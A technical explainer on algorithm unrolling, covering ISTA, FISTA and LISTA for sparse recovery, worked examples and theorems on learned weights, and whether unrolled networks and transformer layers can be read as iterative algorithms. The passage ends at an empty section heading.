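# Algorithm unrolling, learned iterative solvers, and reading transformer layers as iterations

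## Iterative algorithms, unrolling, and layers as iterations

Algorithm unrolling, also called deep unfolding, turns an iterative algorithm into a neural network. An iterative algorithm, or solver, reaches a solution by repeatedly applying an update rule to a current estimate. To unroll it, an engineer fixes the number of repetitions, writes each one as a layer of a network, and trains some of the numbers inside the layers on example problems. Gregor and LeCun (2010) introduced the idea in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* to get approximate answers to a standard signal-processing problem with much less computation than the usual solvers need. Engineers have since unrolled solvers for deblurring photographs, reconstructing medical scans, separating speech signals and steering antennas.

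The designers of an unrolled network build a known algorithm into it before training, which is rare among neural networks. Researchers have proposed that the layers of some trained transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, carry out a named algorithm such as gradient descent or Newton's method. Nobody wrote the algorithm into those transformers, so the proposal rests on comparing the trained network with the algorithm. With an unrolled network, researchers can make the same comparison from a known starting point and see how far training can move a network from the algorithm it is named after.

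### Sparse recovery and the Lasso

Much of the work on unrolling starts from a single problem. A vector x* has n entries, nearly all of them zero. A measuring device returns m numbers

b = Ax* + noise,

where A is a known matrix with m rows and n columns, the measurement matrix or dictionary, and m is smaller than n. The task, sparse recovery, is to find x* from A and b. The positions at which x* is nonzero are its support. In magnetic resonance imaging, for instance, fewer measurements mean less time in the scanner.

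With fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many vectors fit b, and only knowing that x* is sparse can single one out. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues, 2022) surveys results on how many measurements are enough. If x* has s nonzero entries and A is a suitable random matrix, a number of measurements proportional to s·log(n/s) suffices for a standard accuracy guarantee, and no method can achieve that guarantee with fewer, up to a constant factor. For n = 1,000 and s = 10, s·log(n/s) is about 46.

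The direct approach would look for the vector with the fewest nonzeros that still fits b. That means searching through possible supports, and their number explodes with n. The Lasso replaces the count of nonzeros by the sum of absolute values, written ‖x‖₁, and minimises

F(x) = ½‖Ax − b‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

where the positive number λ sets how heavily size counts against fit. (Some authors leave out the ½, which changes the constants below but not the method.) This function is convex, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a false valley. The convenience has a price. The penalty pulls every nonzero entry towards zero, the correct ones included, so the minimiser of the Lasso is generally not x*, as Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, point out. There are then two targets, the Lasso solution and the true vector. The classical solver heads for the Lasso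 solution, while engineers usually grade a trained network against the true vector.

### ISTA and FISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, handles the two terms of F in turn. The squared error is smooth, and its gradient at the current estimate x_k is Aᵀ(Ax_k − b). The absolute values have a kink at zero, so a plain gradient step will not do for them. ISTA therefore replaces the squared error by a simple bowl that touches it at x_k and lies above it everywhere else. The bowl has curvature L, the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Adding the penalty back and completing the square leaves

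x_{k+1} = the minimiser of ½‖x − v‖² + (λ/L)‖x‖₁, with v = x_k − Aᵀ(Ax_k − b)/L.

The vector v is the result of an ordinary gradient step with step size 1/L. What remains splits into n separate problems, one per entry: minimise ½(z − v)² + θ|z| over a single number z, with θ = λ/L. If z is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives z = v − θ, which is consistent only when v exceeds θ. The negative case mirrors it. In between, the minimum sits at the kink. So

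S_θ(v) = v − θ if v > θ, v + θ if v < −θ, and 0 otherwise.

This is soft thresholding: it moves each entry towards zero by θ and sets entries smaller than θ to exactly zero. The whole update is

x_{k+1} = S_{λ/L}(x_k − Aᵀ(Ax_k − b)/L).

*An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) describes ISTA as the classical gradient iteration for least squares with thresholding at every step, and proves that it converges. Each step minimises the penalty plus a quadratic upper bound on the least-squares term, so the objective F never rises from one iterate to the next.

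ISTA is slow, though. *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) proves that after k steps the gap between F(x_k) and its minimum is at most L‖x_0 − x̂‖²/(2k), where x̂ is a Lasso solution. Convergence is called sublinear when the error falls like a power of 1/k, as it does here. Under this bound, guaranteeing a gap one tenth the size requires ten times as many steps.

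Their faster version, FISTA, adds momentum. It takes the ISTA step from a point y_k a little beyond the latest iterate, in the direction of the last move:

y_{k+1} = x_k + ((t_k − 1)/t_{k+1})(x_k − x_{k−1}), with t_1 = 1 and t_{k+1} = (1 + √(1 + 4t_k²))/2.

The multiplier on the last move starts at zero and climbs towards one. Each step takes almost the same amount of computation as before, and the bound improves to 2L‖x_0 − x̂‖²/(k+1)², so ten times the accuracy now takes a little over three times as many steps. In one of Beck and Teboulle's 2009 tests, on a small blurred image with λ set to zero, FISTA reached the same value by iteration 275 that ISTA reached at iteration 10,000.

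These bounds cover the worst case from the first step on, and later work found a better rate. *Local Linear Convergence of ISTA and FISTA on the LASSO Problem* (Tao, Boley and Zhang, 2015) showed that both methods pass through several phases, some of which consist of constant steps, and converge linearly near the solution, where the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. FISTA can be slower than ISTA in that last phase. *Thresholding gradient methods in Hilbert spaces* (Garrigos, Rosasco and Villa, 2017) proved that ISTA converges linearly on the Lasso for any matrix A, and that after finitely many steps it identifies a finite set of positions containing the support.

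Linear convergence can still be slow. Once the support has settled, ISTA is gradient descent on the few columns of A that remain. Each step multiplies the error along a direction in which those columns have singular value σ by 1 − σ²/L. If σ² is a thousandth of L, that factor is 0.999. The usual measure of this problem is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value. Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, converges much faster close to a solution. Its convergence there is quadratic, meaning that each step roughly squares the error, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001.

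### Three vectors in the plane

An example small enough to work by hand shows the phases. Let the columns of A be three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, so m = 2, n = 3, and L = 3/2. With x* = (1, 0, 0), no noise, and λ = 0.1, b is the first column of A and the threshold λ/L is 1/15, or about 0.067.

Starting from zero, the gradient step gives (0.667, −0.333, −0.333), because the first column points partly against the other two, and thresholding turns this into (0.6, −0.267, −0.267). The first entry has moved toward its value in x*, but the other two are wrong because they are zero in x*.

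| Step | ISTA | FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, −0.267, −0.267) | (0.600, −0.267, −0.267) |
| 2 | (0.622, −0.244, −0.244) | (0.622, −0.244, −0.244) |
| 5 | (0.689, −0.178, −0.178) | (0.726, −0.141, −0.141) |
| 8 | (0.756, −0.111, −0.111) | (0.883, 0, 0) |
| 9 | (0.778, −0.089, −0.089) | (0.928, 0, 0) |
| 12 | (0.844, −0.022, −0.022) | (0.898, 0, 0) |
| 13 | (0.867, 0, 0) | (0.897, 0, 0) |
| 16 | (0.899, 0, 0) | (0.900, 0, 0) |

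ISTA moves slowly for twelve steps, raising every entry by exactly 1/45 per step. This happens because the three columns add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three entries leaves Ax unchanged. After the first step, only the penalty falls, and the fit to the measurements does not improve until the false entries reach zero at step 13. From then on, the distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of 3 per step, as given by the formula 1 − σ²/L with σ = 1.

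The limit is (0.9, 0, 0), which solves the Lasso. At this point Aᵀ(b − Ax) is (0.1, −0.05, −0.05). This satisfies the optimality conditions, which require entry i to equal λ times the sign of xᵢ where xᵢ is nonzero and to lie between −λ and λ where xᵢ is zero. F is 0.095 here and 0.1 at the true vector (1, 0, 0), so the true vector does not minimize F. The Lasso solution has the correct support, but its nonzero entry is 0.1 too small.

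FISTA clears the false entries at step 8, then overshoots. Its objective rises from 0.0951 to 0.0954 between steps 8 and 9, so a sound solver need not lower its objective at every step. By step 20, ISTA is closer to the limit than FISTA, which is consistent with what Tao and colleagues found.

### From iterations to layers

Multiplying out the ISTA update gives

x_{k+1} = S_θ(W1 b + W2 x_k), with W1 = Aᵀ/L, W2 = I − AᵀA/L and θ = λ/L.

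A layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. Each ISTA iteration has the same form, so T iterations become T stacked layers, with b fed into every one. Before training, this network returns exactly the ISTA iterate x_T. In the three-vector example, every entry of W2 is 1/3, so each layer averages the entries of the current estimate, adds that average to each entry of W1 b, and thresholds the result.

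The same method works for any iterative algorithm whose update has adjustable parameters and through which errors can be backpropagated. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) describe the general form in *Algorithm Unrolling*. The layers can share one set of parameters, which makes the network recurrent, or each layer can have its own. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of ‖x_T − x*‖² over many pairs of measurements and true vectors.

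This loss depends only on the last layer's output, so it does not require the intermediate vectors to be good estimates, although some designers add terms that do. It also measures distance to x*, whereas ISTA minimises F. In the three-vector example, a network that returns (1, 0, 0) has zero loss, and one that reproduces ISTA's limit does not. Training can therefore favour a network whose output does not minimise F.

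How far an unrolled network can depart from the original solver depends on which parts the designer makes trainable. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options by how much of the solver they preserve. The option that preserves the most trains only the step sizes and similar settings. For example, ISTA with a trainable step size and threshold has two trainable numbers per layer. The measurement matrix A still appears in the update, so a user can substitute a different matrix without retraining.

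Learning the matrices as well adds many more parameters. W1, W2 and the threshold together hold 16 numbers per layer in the three-vector example, and hundreds of thousands at realistic sizes. The network no longer takes A as an input, because the weights contain whatever it needs from A. LISTA, the learned version of ISTA, takes this approach. If each layer has its own matrices, there may be no single function that all the layers minimise. Melnyk and Neumayer acknowledge that with separate parameters for each update, the network can no longer be interpreted as optimising one fixed objective.

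In the most heavily learned versions, the designer trains the update itself, either by adding a correction from a small neural network or by replacing whole parts of the iteration with such networks. Little then remains of the original algorithm beyond which quantities feed into which.

Monga and colleagues hold that one can naturally read a trained unrolled network as a "parameter optimized algorithm". That reading is hard to dispute when the network learns step sizes, but it has to be checked empirically when the network learns free matrices, because the learned matrices may not define anything like the original iteration.

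### Why a transformer's layers look like iterations

A transformer holds a vector for every position in its input, and each layer adds something to that vector. If x_l is the vector on entering layer l, then

x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l),

where f_l stands for the layer's computation: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network. The running vector is called the residual stream. Gradient descent on a function F with step size η has the same shape,

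x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇F(x_k),

with −η∇F in the place of f_l. Both start from a rough vector and correct it by repeated additions, and it is a short step from there to calling the layers iterations and the residual stream an estimate.

Any function g that maps vectors to vectors of the same length can be written as g(x) = x + f(x) by setting f(x) = g(x) − x, so this form alone doesn't show that layers are steps of an iterative algorithm. That interpretation is informative only if the f_l are restricted. An iterative algorithm applies the same rule at every step, perhaps with a changing step size, whereas a standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so layer 9 need not do the same thing as layer 8.

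In an unrolled network, the vector x_l between layers has n entries and is a candidate solution by construction, so before training one can compare it directly with the corresponding iterate. The residual stream of a transformer is usually much wider than the answer and also carries other information. Comparing it with an algorithm therefore requires choosing a readout, a map from the stream to an estimate, and the result may depend on that choice.

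### Four meanings of "this network runs algorithm X"

At its weakest, the sentence means only that, on some specified set of inputs, the network's final answer agrees with the algorithm's answer after some number of steps. This is easy to test, but it does not show which algorithm the network runs, since different algorithms for one problem can reach the same answer. After 20 steps of the three-vector example, ISTA and FISTA both return 0.9000, 0, 0 to four decimals, so comparing outputs at that point could not distinguish them.

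A stronger claim is that the vector after each layer matches a particular iterate. At step 8, ISTA and FISTA are easy to tell apart because one still has its false entries and the other does not. Testing this claim requires a rule for pairing layers with steps and, in a transformer, a readout. Either choice can make the match look closer than it is. Almost any method that works gets closer to the answer as it runs, so two falling error curves are weak evidence that the vectors agree.

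Someone may also mean that the network has the same weights as the algorithm, for example that W1 equals Aᵀ/L. Exact equality proves the first two claims for every input, but near-equality does not, because small deviations can add up over the layers. A mismatch does not refute the other claims, since different weights can compute the same thing. For example, if we double W1 and the thresholds in unrolled ISTA and leave W2 unchanged, every intermediate vector is exactly twice the ISTA iterate, and halving the last one gives the ISTA answer. A fair comparison of weights has to allow for such changes of scale or coordinates.

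Finally, the sentence can mean that the network behaves like the algorithm when run longer, perturbed or given unusual inputs. Much of an algorithm's practical value comes from how it behaves under these conditions. Shlezinger and colleagues list as an advantage of iterative solvers that the same update rule works for new measurement matrices and problem sizes. ISTA also recovers from perturbations. If we add 0.3 to the second entry at step 14 of the example, the next step sets that entry back to zero. The perturbation also raises the first entry to 0.996, but it then returns to 0.9. If x* is (10, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0), ISTA still finds the correct support and converges to (9.9, 0, 0), though it now needs 148 steps to set the false entries to zero.

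Even the untrained network fails in that last case. A 13-layer copy of ISTA, with every weight correct, sets the false entries to exactly zero when x* = (1, 0, 0), but returns roughly (6.87, −3.00, −3.00) when x* = (10, 0, 0). ISTA itself would have kept iterating. Adding layers to the untrained copy fixes the error, because each layer is one more ISTA step. A trained network has no such guarantee, because it was trained at one depth and on one distribution of problems. Melnyk and Neumayer similarly describe LISTA's speed-up as holding for new data as long as the data follow the training distribution.

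## LISTA: training the matrices of a sparse-coding algorithm

Gregor and LeCun designed LISTA for image recognition. Around 2010, many recognition systems described each small patch of an image by a sparse code. The pixels of the patch form the vector b, each column of A holds a typical pattern, such as an edge at some angle, and the code x weights a few of these patterns so that they add up to the patch. Computing x means solving a Lasso problem, and solving one for every patch of every image was too slow for real-time use.

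A patch of a photograph has no true sparse vector to recover, so Gregor and LeCun trained LISTA to return the Lasso solution. Much of the later work instead trains towards a known x*. LISTA and FISTA had the same target in Gregor and LeCun's experiment, which compared only how close each came to it in a given number of steps.

### Two matrices and a vector of thresholds

LISTA keeps the form of the ISTA update and trains the numbers in it. For a chosen number of iterations T, the network computes

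x_0 = S_θ(W1 b), then x_t = S_θ(W1 b + W2 x_{t−1}) for t = 1, …, T.

Each row of the filter matrix, W1, measures how strongly the patch matches one pattern. The entries of the code, or units, act on one another through the mutual inhibition matrix, W2. ISTA computes both matrices from A and uses one threshold for all units, while LISTA learns both matrices and a separate threshold for each unit.

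All iterations share the same W1, W2 and θ, so a network with 100 pixels and 400 units has 40,000 + 160,000 + 400 = 200,400 trainable parameters at any depth. Many later papers, including those by Shlezinger and colleagues, use the name LISTA for a network with separate matrices in each layer. The 2010 version is closer to ISTA because it also repeats a single update rule.

In each training step, Gregor and LeCun computed a patch's Lasso solution with coordinate descent, a slower but exact solver needed only during training. They then ran the patch through the network and adjusted the weights by backpropagation to reduce the squared distance between the network's output and the Lasso solution.

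### Explaining away

The inhibition matrix matters most when two patterns look alike. Suppose a patch contains an edge, and the dictionary has two edge patterns at nearly the same angle. Both match the patch well, but a sparse code should use only the better one. Gregor and LeCun call this "explaining away", meaning that once one unit accounts for the edge, the other should switch off. A network that only multiplies b by W1 and thresholds the result can't do this in general, because each unit responds to the patch independently of the others.

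A dictionary with two columns shows the mechanism. Let a₁ and a₂ be unit vectors with inner product 0.9, let λ = 0.1, and let the patch be exactly a₁. The Lasso solution is (0.9, 0), but ISTA's first step activates both units, giving about (0.47, 0.42). The off-diagonal entries of W2 are about −0.47, so each active unit lowers the other. The first unit starts slightly larger and its lead grows a little at each step, but the second reaches zero only at step 42.

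### Results on image patches

Gregor and LeCun drew 10×10 patches at random from the Berkeley image database, removed each patch's mean, normalised its variance and discarded patches with little contrast. With λ = 0.5 they learned one dictionary of 100 patterns and another of 400. The table gives the squared distance from each method's code to the Lasso solution.

| Dictionary | Trained W1 with a scaled tanh, no inhibition | Trained W1 with soft thresholding, no inhibition | LISTA, 1 iteration | LISTA, 3 iterations | LISTA, 7 iterations | FISTA, 1 iteration |
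|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 8.6 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 21 |
| 400 units | 10.7 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 | 22 |

FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA with 100 units, and 35 iterations with 400 units. Gregor and LeCun summarise this as a roughly 20-fold speed-up for approximate solutions.

Counting iterations slightly overstates LISTA's advantage. The count leaves out x_0, which is already the output of a trained layer. With 400 units, multiplying by W2 also takes up to 160,000 multiplications, while FISTA can apply A and then Aᵀ with 80,000. Neither effect comes close to offsetting a factor of 20 or more.

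Most of the gap to FISTA closes before the inhibition matrix is used. Training only the filter matrix and thresholds reduces the error to 3.29 with a dictionary of 100 units and 4.82 with one of 400, and one iteration of inhibition then roughly halves it. Going from one iteration to seven cuts the error by two thirds with 100 units but only by one third with 400. Each LISTA entry comes from a separately trained network, so the table doesn't show whether the error falls from layer to layer within the seven-iteration network.

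To reduce the computation W2 requires, Gregor and LeCun held most of its entries at zero during training, choosing those that are smallest in the classical matrix I − AᵀA. Removing about 80% of W2's entries raised the error of a one-iteration network from about 1.6 to about 2.0, still well below that of a network with no inhibition. They concluded that a small amount of inhibition fitted to the data is enough. The result suggests that the classical matrix remains a useful guide to which units need to interact, although they did not report a comparison with deleting entries at random.

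### Why a few steps can be enough

Gregor and LeCun explain that LISTA can beat ISTA and coordinate descent in a few steps because it only has to work for inputs like those in its training set, while ISTA has to work for every possible b.

With the two-column dictionary, learned matrices can save many iterations. Suppose every patch in the training set is a positive multiple of either a₁ or a₂. Set W1 to the inverse of A, every threshold to 0.1, and W2 to zero. For the patch a₁, this network computes (1, 0) and thresholds it to (0.9, 0), which is the exact Lasso solution. This takes one layer, whereas ISTA needed 42 steps just to switch off the second unit. The network is also exact for every other patch in the set.

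Suppose the network is then given the patch a₁ − a₂. The correct code is (0, 0), because the patch is too faint to justify a nonzero code at this λ. ISTA returns this code at its first iteration, but the network returns (0.9, −0.9). A network can thus have zero error on its training distribution and still fail to solve the Lasso on other inputs. *Learning to solve TV regularized problems with unrolled algorithms* (2020) describes the same limitation for unrolled solvers that penalize differences between neighbouring values. The learned algorithm is valid only for inputs from the training distribution, and may not converge on inputs that are too different.

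Gregor and LeCun also warn that LISTA is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal code if it runs for more iterations than it was trained for. In a simple case with one unit, A = 1 and no penalty, the correct answer is x = b, and a network with one iteration returns W1(1 + W2)b. Both W1 = 1, W2 = 0 and W1 = ½, W2 = 1 give zero loss, so training at that fixed depth gives no reason to prefer the first pair. With the first pair, the network returns b after any number of iterations, but with the second it returns b after one, 1.5b after two and 2b after three.

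### What training rediscovered, and what depended on the start

Gregor and LeCun also trained the nonlinearity, in the simple encoder without inhibition rather than in LISTA. In one version the function was a weighted sum of bell curves with trainable centres and widths; in another it was a chain of straight segments with trainable corner points. Although both could have taken many shapes, the learned function looked very much like soft thresholding with slightly rounded corners, and its error was only slightly lower. They kept soft thresholding for the remaining experiments.

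This is better evidence for an algorithmic component than finding soft thresholding in a network that had it built in, since training could have produced something else. But the training target favoured this outcome, because the network was learning to reproduce Lasso solutions, and soft thresholding gives the exact Lasso solution when there is one measurement and one unknown. Other targets might have produced a different curve.

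Their second network, learned coordinate descent or LCoD, unrolls a solver that changes one entry of x at a time. Classical coordinate descent keeps a running vector, which starts at Aᵀb. At each step it thresholds this vector to find the value each entry of x would take, picks the entry that would change most, updates that entry, and corrects the running vector with one column of I − AᵀA. A step therefore takes about as many operations as x has entries, whereas a full multiplication by W2 takes the square of that number. LCoD keeps this procedure but learns the two matrices and the thresholds.

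Five steps of LCoD reached the same error as 100 steps of classical coordinate descent. The codes were also good enough for classifying handwritten digits from MNIST. A classifier using ten-step LCoD codes of image patches had an error rate of 1.42%, compared with 1.33% for fully converged codes, which took almost 18 times as long to compute. Gregor and LeCun regard differences below 0.1 percentage points as insignificant on this dataset. When exact codes are needed, they suggest starting ordinary coordinate descent from LCoD's answer, which restores the classical guarantee.

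The advantage disappeared with many steps, where networks trained from random matrices did worse than classical coordinate descent. Starting the training from the classical matrices improved these networks significantly. It seemed to make networks with few steps worse, but Gregor and LeCun show no data for this.

One plausible explanation is that good weights for a long network lie near the classical ones, while those for a short network lie elsewhere. Training may also have trouble finding good weights for long networks from a random start. In either case, the trained weights depend on the initial ones. If a trained unrolled network still resembles the algorithm it came from, the resemblance may be left over from its initial weights. An ordinary transformer starts from random weights, so any resemblance to an algorithm needs another explanation.

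### How the recipe spread

Researchers soon applied the method to other solvers. Monga and colleagues list 19 unrolled networks published between 2014 and 2020, 12 of them in 2018 and 2019. The first unrolls an algorithm for factorising non-negative matrices and separates speech signals. Others remove rain from photographs, detect lung nodules or estimate the state of a power grid. One network for magnetic resonance imaging matched the accuracy of conventional iterative methods with 10% less data and ran about 40 times faster. Scarlett and colleagues note that unrolled networks featured prominently in fastMRI, a competition in reconstructing such scans. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists more recent uses, including wireless communications, image segmentation and small-target detection, as well as designs that combine unrolling with transformers.

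In their December 2025 survey, Shlezinger and colleagues divide the range from trained step sizes to fully trained updates into four classes and compare how interpretable the classes are.

| Class | What training changes | Example | Interpretability, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned hyperparameters | Step sizes, thresholds and similar settings | Antenna steering with learned step sizes | Full |
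| Learned objective parameters | Also the matrices and penalties that define the problem, possibly in each layer | LISTA | Structural |
| Learned correction term | A small network that adjusts the result of each classical update | Power allocation in wireless networks | Largely preserved |
| DNN inductive bias | Neural networks that replace parts of the update or all of it | DeepSIC, which separates the signals of several transmitters | Partial |

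They also built one network of each class from the same solver, to split a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. Each network had ten layers, while the classical solver needed over 100,000 iterations to converge. When the solver's description of the data was correct, all four networks did about equally well, although the first had 30 trainable numbers and the last had ten million. When the description contained errors, the network with learned objective parameters did best. On this task, training the matrices helped when the source algorithm was solving a slightly wrong problem, because training could move the network away from that problem.

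### Does the origin make the network interpretable?

Papers on unrolling often present interpretability as a benefit that comes with the method. Monga and colleagues write that the layers "naturally inherit interpretability from the iteration procedure". Melnyk and Neumayer say that unrolling overcomes the lack of interpretability in conventional networks. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls its unrolled networks "white box" and conventional ones "black box".

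Part of this is true whatever the weights are. In any LISTA network, W1 compares the patch with stored patterns, W2 lets units influence one another, and the thresholds switch off weak units. This would be true even if both matrices held random numbers, though the network would then compute nothing useful. It therefore describes the architecture, and little of what a particular network has learned.

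Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They call an interpretation generic if it applies to every network with the same architecture, and specific if it depends on the values of the weights. They cite LISTA as the canonical example of unrolling, and argue that such work typically offers only generic interpretations. Ordinary training can move the weights to a point with no clear relation to the original algorithm, a problem they call the "algorithmic alignment gap".

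*Model-Based Deep Learning* (2022) makes the more substantial claim that the vectors between layers can be read as gradually improving estimates of the answer, as in an iterative solver. That would give insight into a trained network, but a loss on the final output alone doesn't ensure that the estimates improve from layer to layer. *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023) says that unrolled networks inherit interpretability, but also calls them brittle because training does not regulate what happens across the intermediate layers.

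The benefits that these papers claim are also in tension. Monga and colleagues say that departing slightly from the original algorithm can improve performance significantly, and *Model-Based Deep Learning* says that the departure overcomes errors in the solver's model of the task. But if a network performs better because it departs from the algorithm, then the algorithm is a less reliable description of what the network does.

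Evidence from trained weights is mixed. Ben Sahel, Bryan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging*, discuss a LISTA-based network that sharpens microscope images. Its learned filters have shapes similar to the microscope's blur pattern. ISTA's own filters would have that shape too, because the columns of A are shifted copies of the pattern, so this feature of the original algorithm survived training. But Ben Sahel and colleagues also say that learned weights may be less interpretable than an algorithm's own step, and that unrolled networks "no longer explicitly solve the optimization problems they are based on".

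Nareddy, Perumal and Seelamantula (2025), in *Some Intriguing Observations on the Learnt Matrices in Deep Unfolded Networks*, found less of the source. They trained LISTA with measurement matrices whose entries came from Gaussian, Bernoulli, exponential or uniform distributions, and in every case the entries of the learned matrices followed a Gaussian distribution. For W2 this is not very surprising, because even the classical version contains sums of many products, which tend towards a Gaussian. The classical W1 is different: it is just Aᵀ divided by a constant, so with a Bernoulli A its entries would take only two values. The learned matrices also had singular values above one, which the classical W2 never has. Recovery was stable all the same, and Nareddy and colleagues could only conjecture that the thresholding was responsible. They write that the reasons for the success of unrolled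 networks are not fully understood, which would be odd if interpretability came automatically with the design. (Later theorems do tie W1 and W2 to each other as depth grows.)

Some designs keep a network interpretable by restricting what training can change. In the network from *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (Tolooshams and Ba, 2021), training changes only a dictionary, and every layer computes its matrices from that dictionary exactly as ISTA would. With enough layers, the encoder still solves the Lasso problem defined by its current dictionary. Tolooshams and Ba also derived a formula linking the learned dictionary to the training data, so a user can investigate which training images a given pattern came from. They knew of no earlier mathematical characterisation of the interpretability of unrolled networks.

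Zhang and colleagues propose a looser restriction for networks in general. They start from weights that carry out a known algorithm exactly, then limit how far training may move them. If the total distance is at most R, their bound on the gap between training error and error on new data grows in proportion to R and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. They claim only that the trained network "roughly retains" the original interpretation. This caution is justified because distance between weights is an imperfect measure of distance between computations, as doubling W1 and the thresholds of unrolled ISTA showed. If Gregor and LeCun's remark about short networks holds more widely, staying close to the classical weights could also hurt performance most at the small depths for which people unroll algorithms.

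## What the weights of a trained LISTA converge to

LISTA's training loss does not refer to ISTA, but two theorems, from 2018 and 2019, tightly constrain the last layers of a LISTA network whose answers become exact as it gets deeper. If the network recovers the true vector x*, the thresholds in those layers shrink to zero and W1 determines W2. If it finds the Lasso solution instead, the last layers are ISTA steps.

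### Recovering the true vector

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, study LISTA with separate parameters in each layer,

x_{k+1} = S_{θ_k}(W1_k b + W2_k x_k).

They consider noiseless measurements of every vector x* that has at most s nonzero entries, with s at least 2, and no entry larger than some bound B. Suppose that the output approaches x* as layers are added, uniformly over all these vectors, and that the matrices W2_k stay bounded. Then

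W2_k − (I − W1_k A) → 0 and θ_k → 0.

Melnyk and Neumayer give a short version of the proof. Far into the network, both x_k and x_{k+1} are nearly x*, so a late layer has to leave x* almost unchanged. Take an x* whose only nonzero entry is the first, and let it be positive. If the layer leaves x* exactly unchanged, then its first entry satisfies

x*₁ = [W2 x* + W1 A x*]₁ − θ, which means [(I − W2 − W1 A)x*]₁ = −θ.

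The same equation must hold for 2x*. Doubling x* doubles the left side but leaves the right side at −θ, so θ must be zero. Then (I − W2 − W1 A)x* must be zero on the support of every sparse x*. Vectors with two nonzero entries are enough to test every entry of I − W2 − W1 A, so the whole matrix must be zero.

Putting W2 = I − W1 A into the layer gives

x_{k+1} = S_{θ_k}(x_k + W1_k(b − Ax_k)).

This has the form of an ISTA step, with W1 in place of Aᵀ/L. The theorem does not constrain W1 itself, so the correction W1(b − Ax_k) may not reduce the squared error. The coupling is therefore weak evidence that a trained network runs ISTA, since any layer of this form that leaves sparse vectors unchanged must have it.

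Melnyk and Neumayer point out that ISTA's constant threshold, λ/L, doesn't contradict the theorem, because ISTA converges to the Lasso solution and the theorem only covers networks that converge to x*. A classical way to get closer to x* is to solve the Lasso with a large λ, reduce λ to, say, a tenth of its value, and solve again from the previous solution. LISTA's falling thresholds follow the same pattern.

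### Weights that converge quickly

Chen and colleagues also proved that, with the coupling in place, suitable weights shrink the error by a constant factor per layer, starting at the first. The construction assumes that the columns a_i of A have length one. It uses a matrix W with one column w_i for each a_i, chosen so that w_iᵀa_i = 1 and the largest |w_iᵀa_j| with j ≠ i is as small as possible. This minimum, μ, is the generalised mutual coherence of A. It measures how much an error in one entry of x affects the others when a layer multiplies the residual b − Ax_k by Wᵀ. Every layer uses Wᵀ as its W1 and sets its threshold to μ times the largest total error possible at that depth for any allowed x*.

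With these thresholds, no false entries appear. An entry outside the support receives only leakage from errors inside the support. This leakage is at most μ times the total error, so thresholding sets the entry to zero. Inside the support, leakage and thresholding both contribute to the next error, and each layer multiplies the worst-case total error by at most (2s − 1)μ. This factor is below one if s < (1 + 1/μ)/2. With noisy measurements, the error falls in the same way until it reaches a multiple of the noise level.

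In the three-vector example, the best W is A itself and μ is 1/2. The condition then allows only one nonzero entry. No method can recover every vector with two nonzero entries, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same measurements. If no entry exceeds 1, the worst-case error starts at 1 and halves at every layer, so the thresholds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For x* = (1, 0, 0), the first layer computes (1, −1/2, −1/2) and thresholds it to (1/2, 0, 0).

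| Layer or step | Network with shrinking thresholds | Its Lasso objective F (λ = 0.1) | ISTA (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0, 0) | 0.1750 | (0.600, −0.267, −0.267) |
| 2 | (0.750, 0, 0) | 0.1063 | (0.622, −0.244, −0.244) |
| 3 | (0.875, 0, 0) | 0.0953 | (0.644, −0.222, −0.222) |
| 4 | (0.938, 0, 0) | 0.0957 | (0.667, −0.200, −0.200) |
| 8 | (0.996, 0, 0) | 0.0996 | (0.756, −0.111, −0.111) |
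| 13 | (1.000, 0, 0) | 0.1000 | (0.867, 0, 0) |

By the fourth layer, the network's estimate is closer to x* than ISTA will ever get, since ISTA converges to the Lasso solution, (0.9, 0, 0). The estimate passes that solution between layers 3 and 4, and the objective F falls for three layers and then rises towards 0.1. The network is approaching a different vector from ISTA, so it would be misleading to call it a faster way of running ISTA.

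The speed also depends on knowing the size of the entries in advance. For x* = (3, 0, 0), the same first layer returns (5/2, −1, −1), because the leakage is now 3/2 and the threshold removes only 1/2. The later thresholds add up to another 1/2, which is too little to clear the false entries, and the output settles at (7/3, −2/3, −2/3). This vector differs from x* by the same amount in every entry, so it fits the measurements perfectly and leaves no residual for further layers to correct. ISTA with λ = 0.1 applies a threshold of 1/15 at every step. It clears the false entries at step 43 and converges to (2.9, 0, 0).

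Redoing the calculation with B = 3 gives thresholds of 3/2, 3/4, 3/8 and so on, which recover (3, 0, 0). They also recover (1, 0, 0), but more slowly, because the first layer now returns zero. The network needs a few more layers if the bound is too large, but a bound that is too small can make the answer wrong at any depth. A trained network gets this information about scale from its training data.

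### What training found

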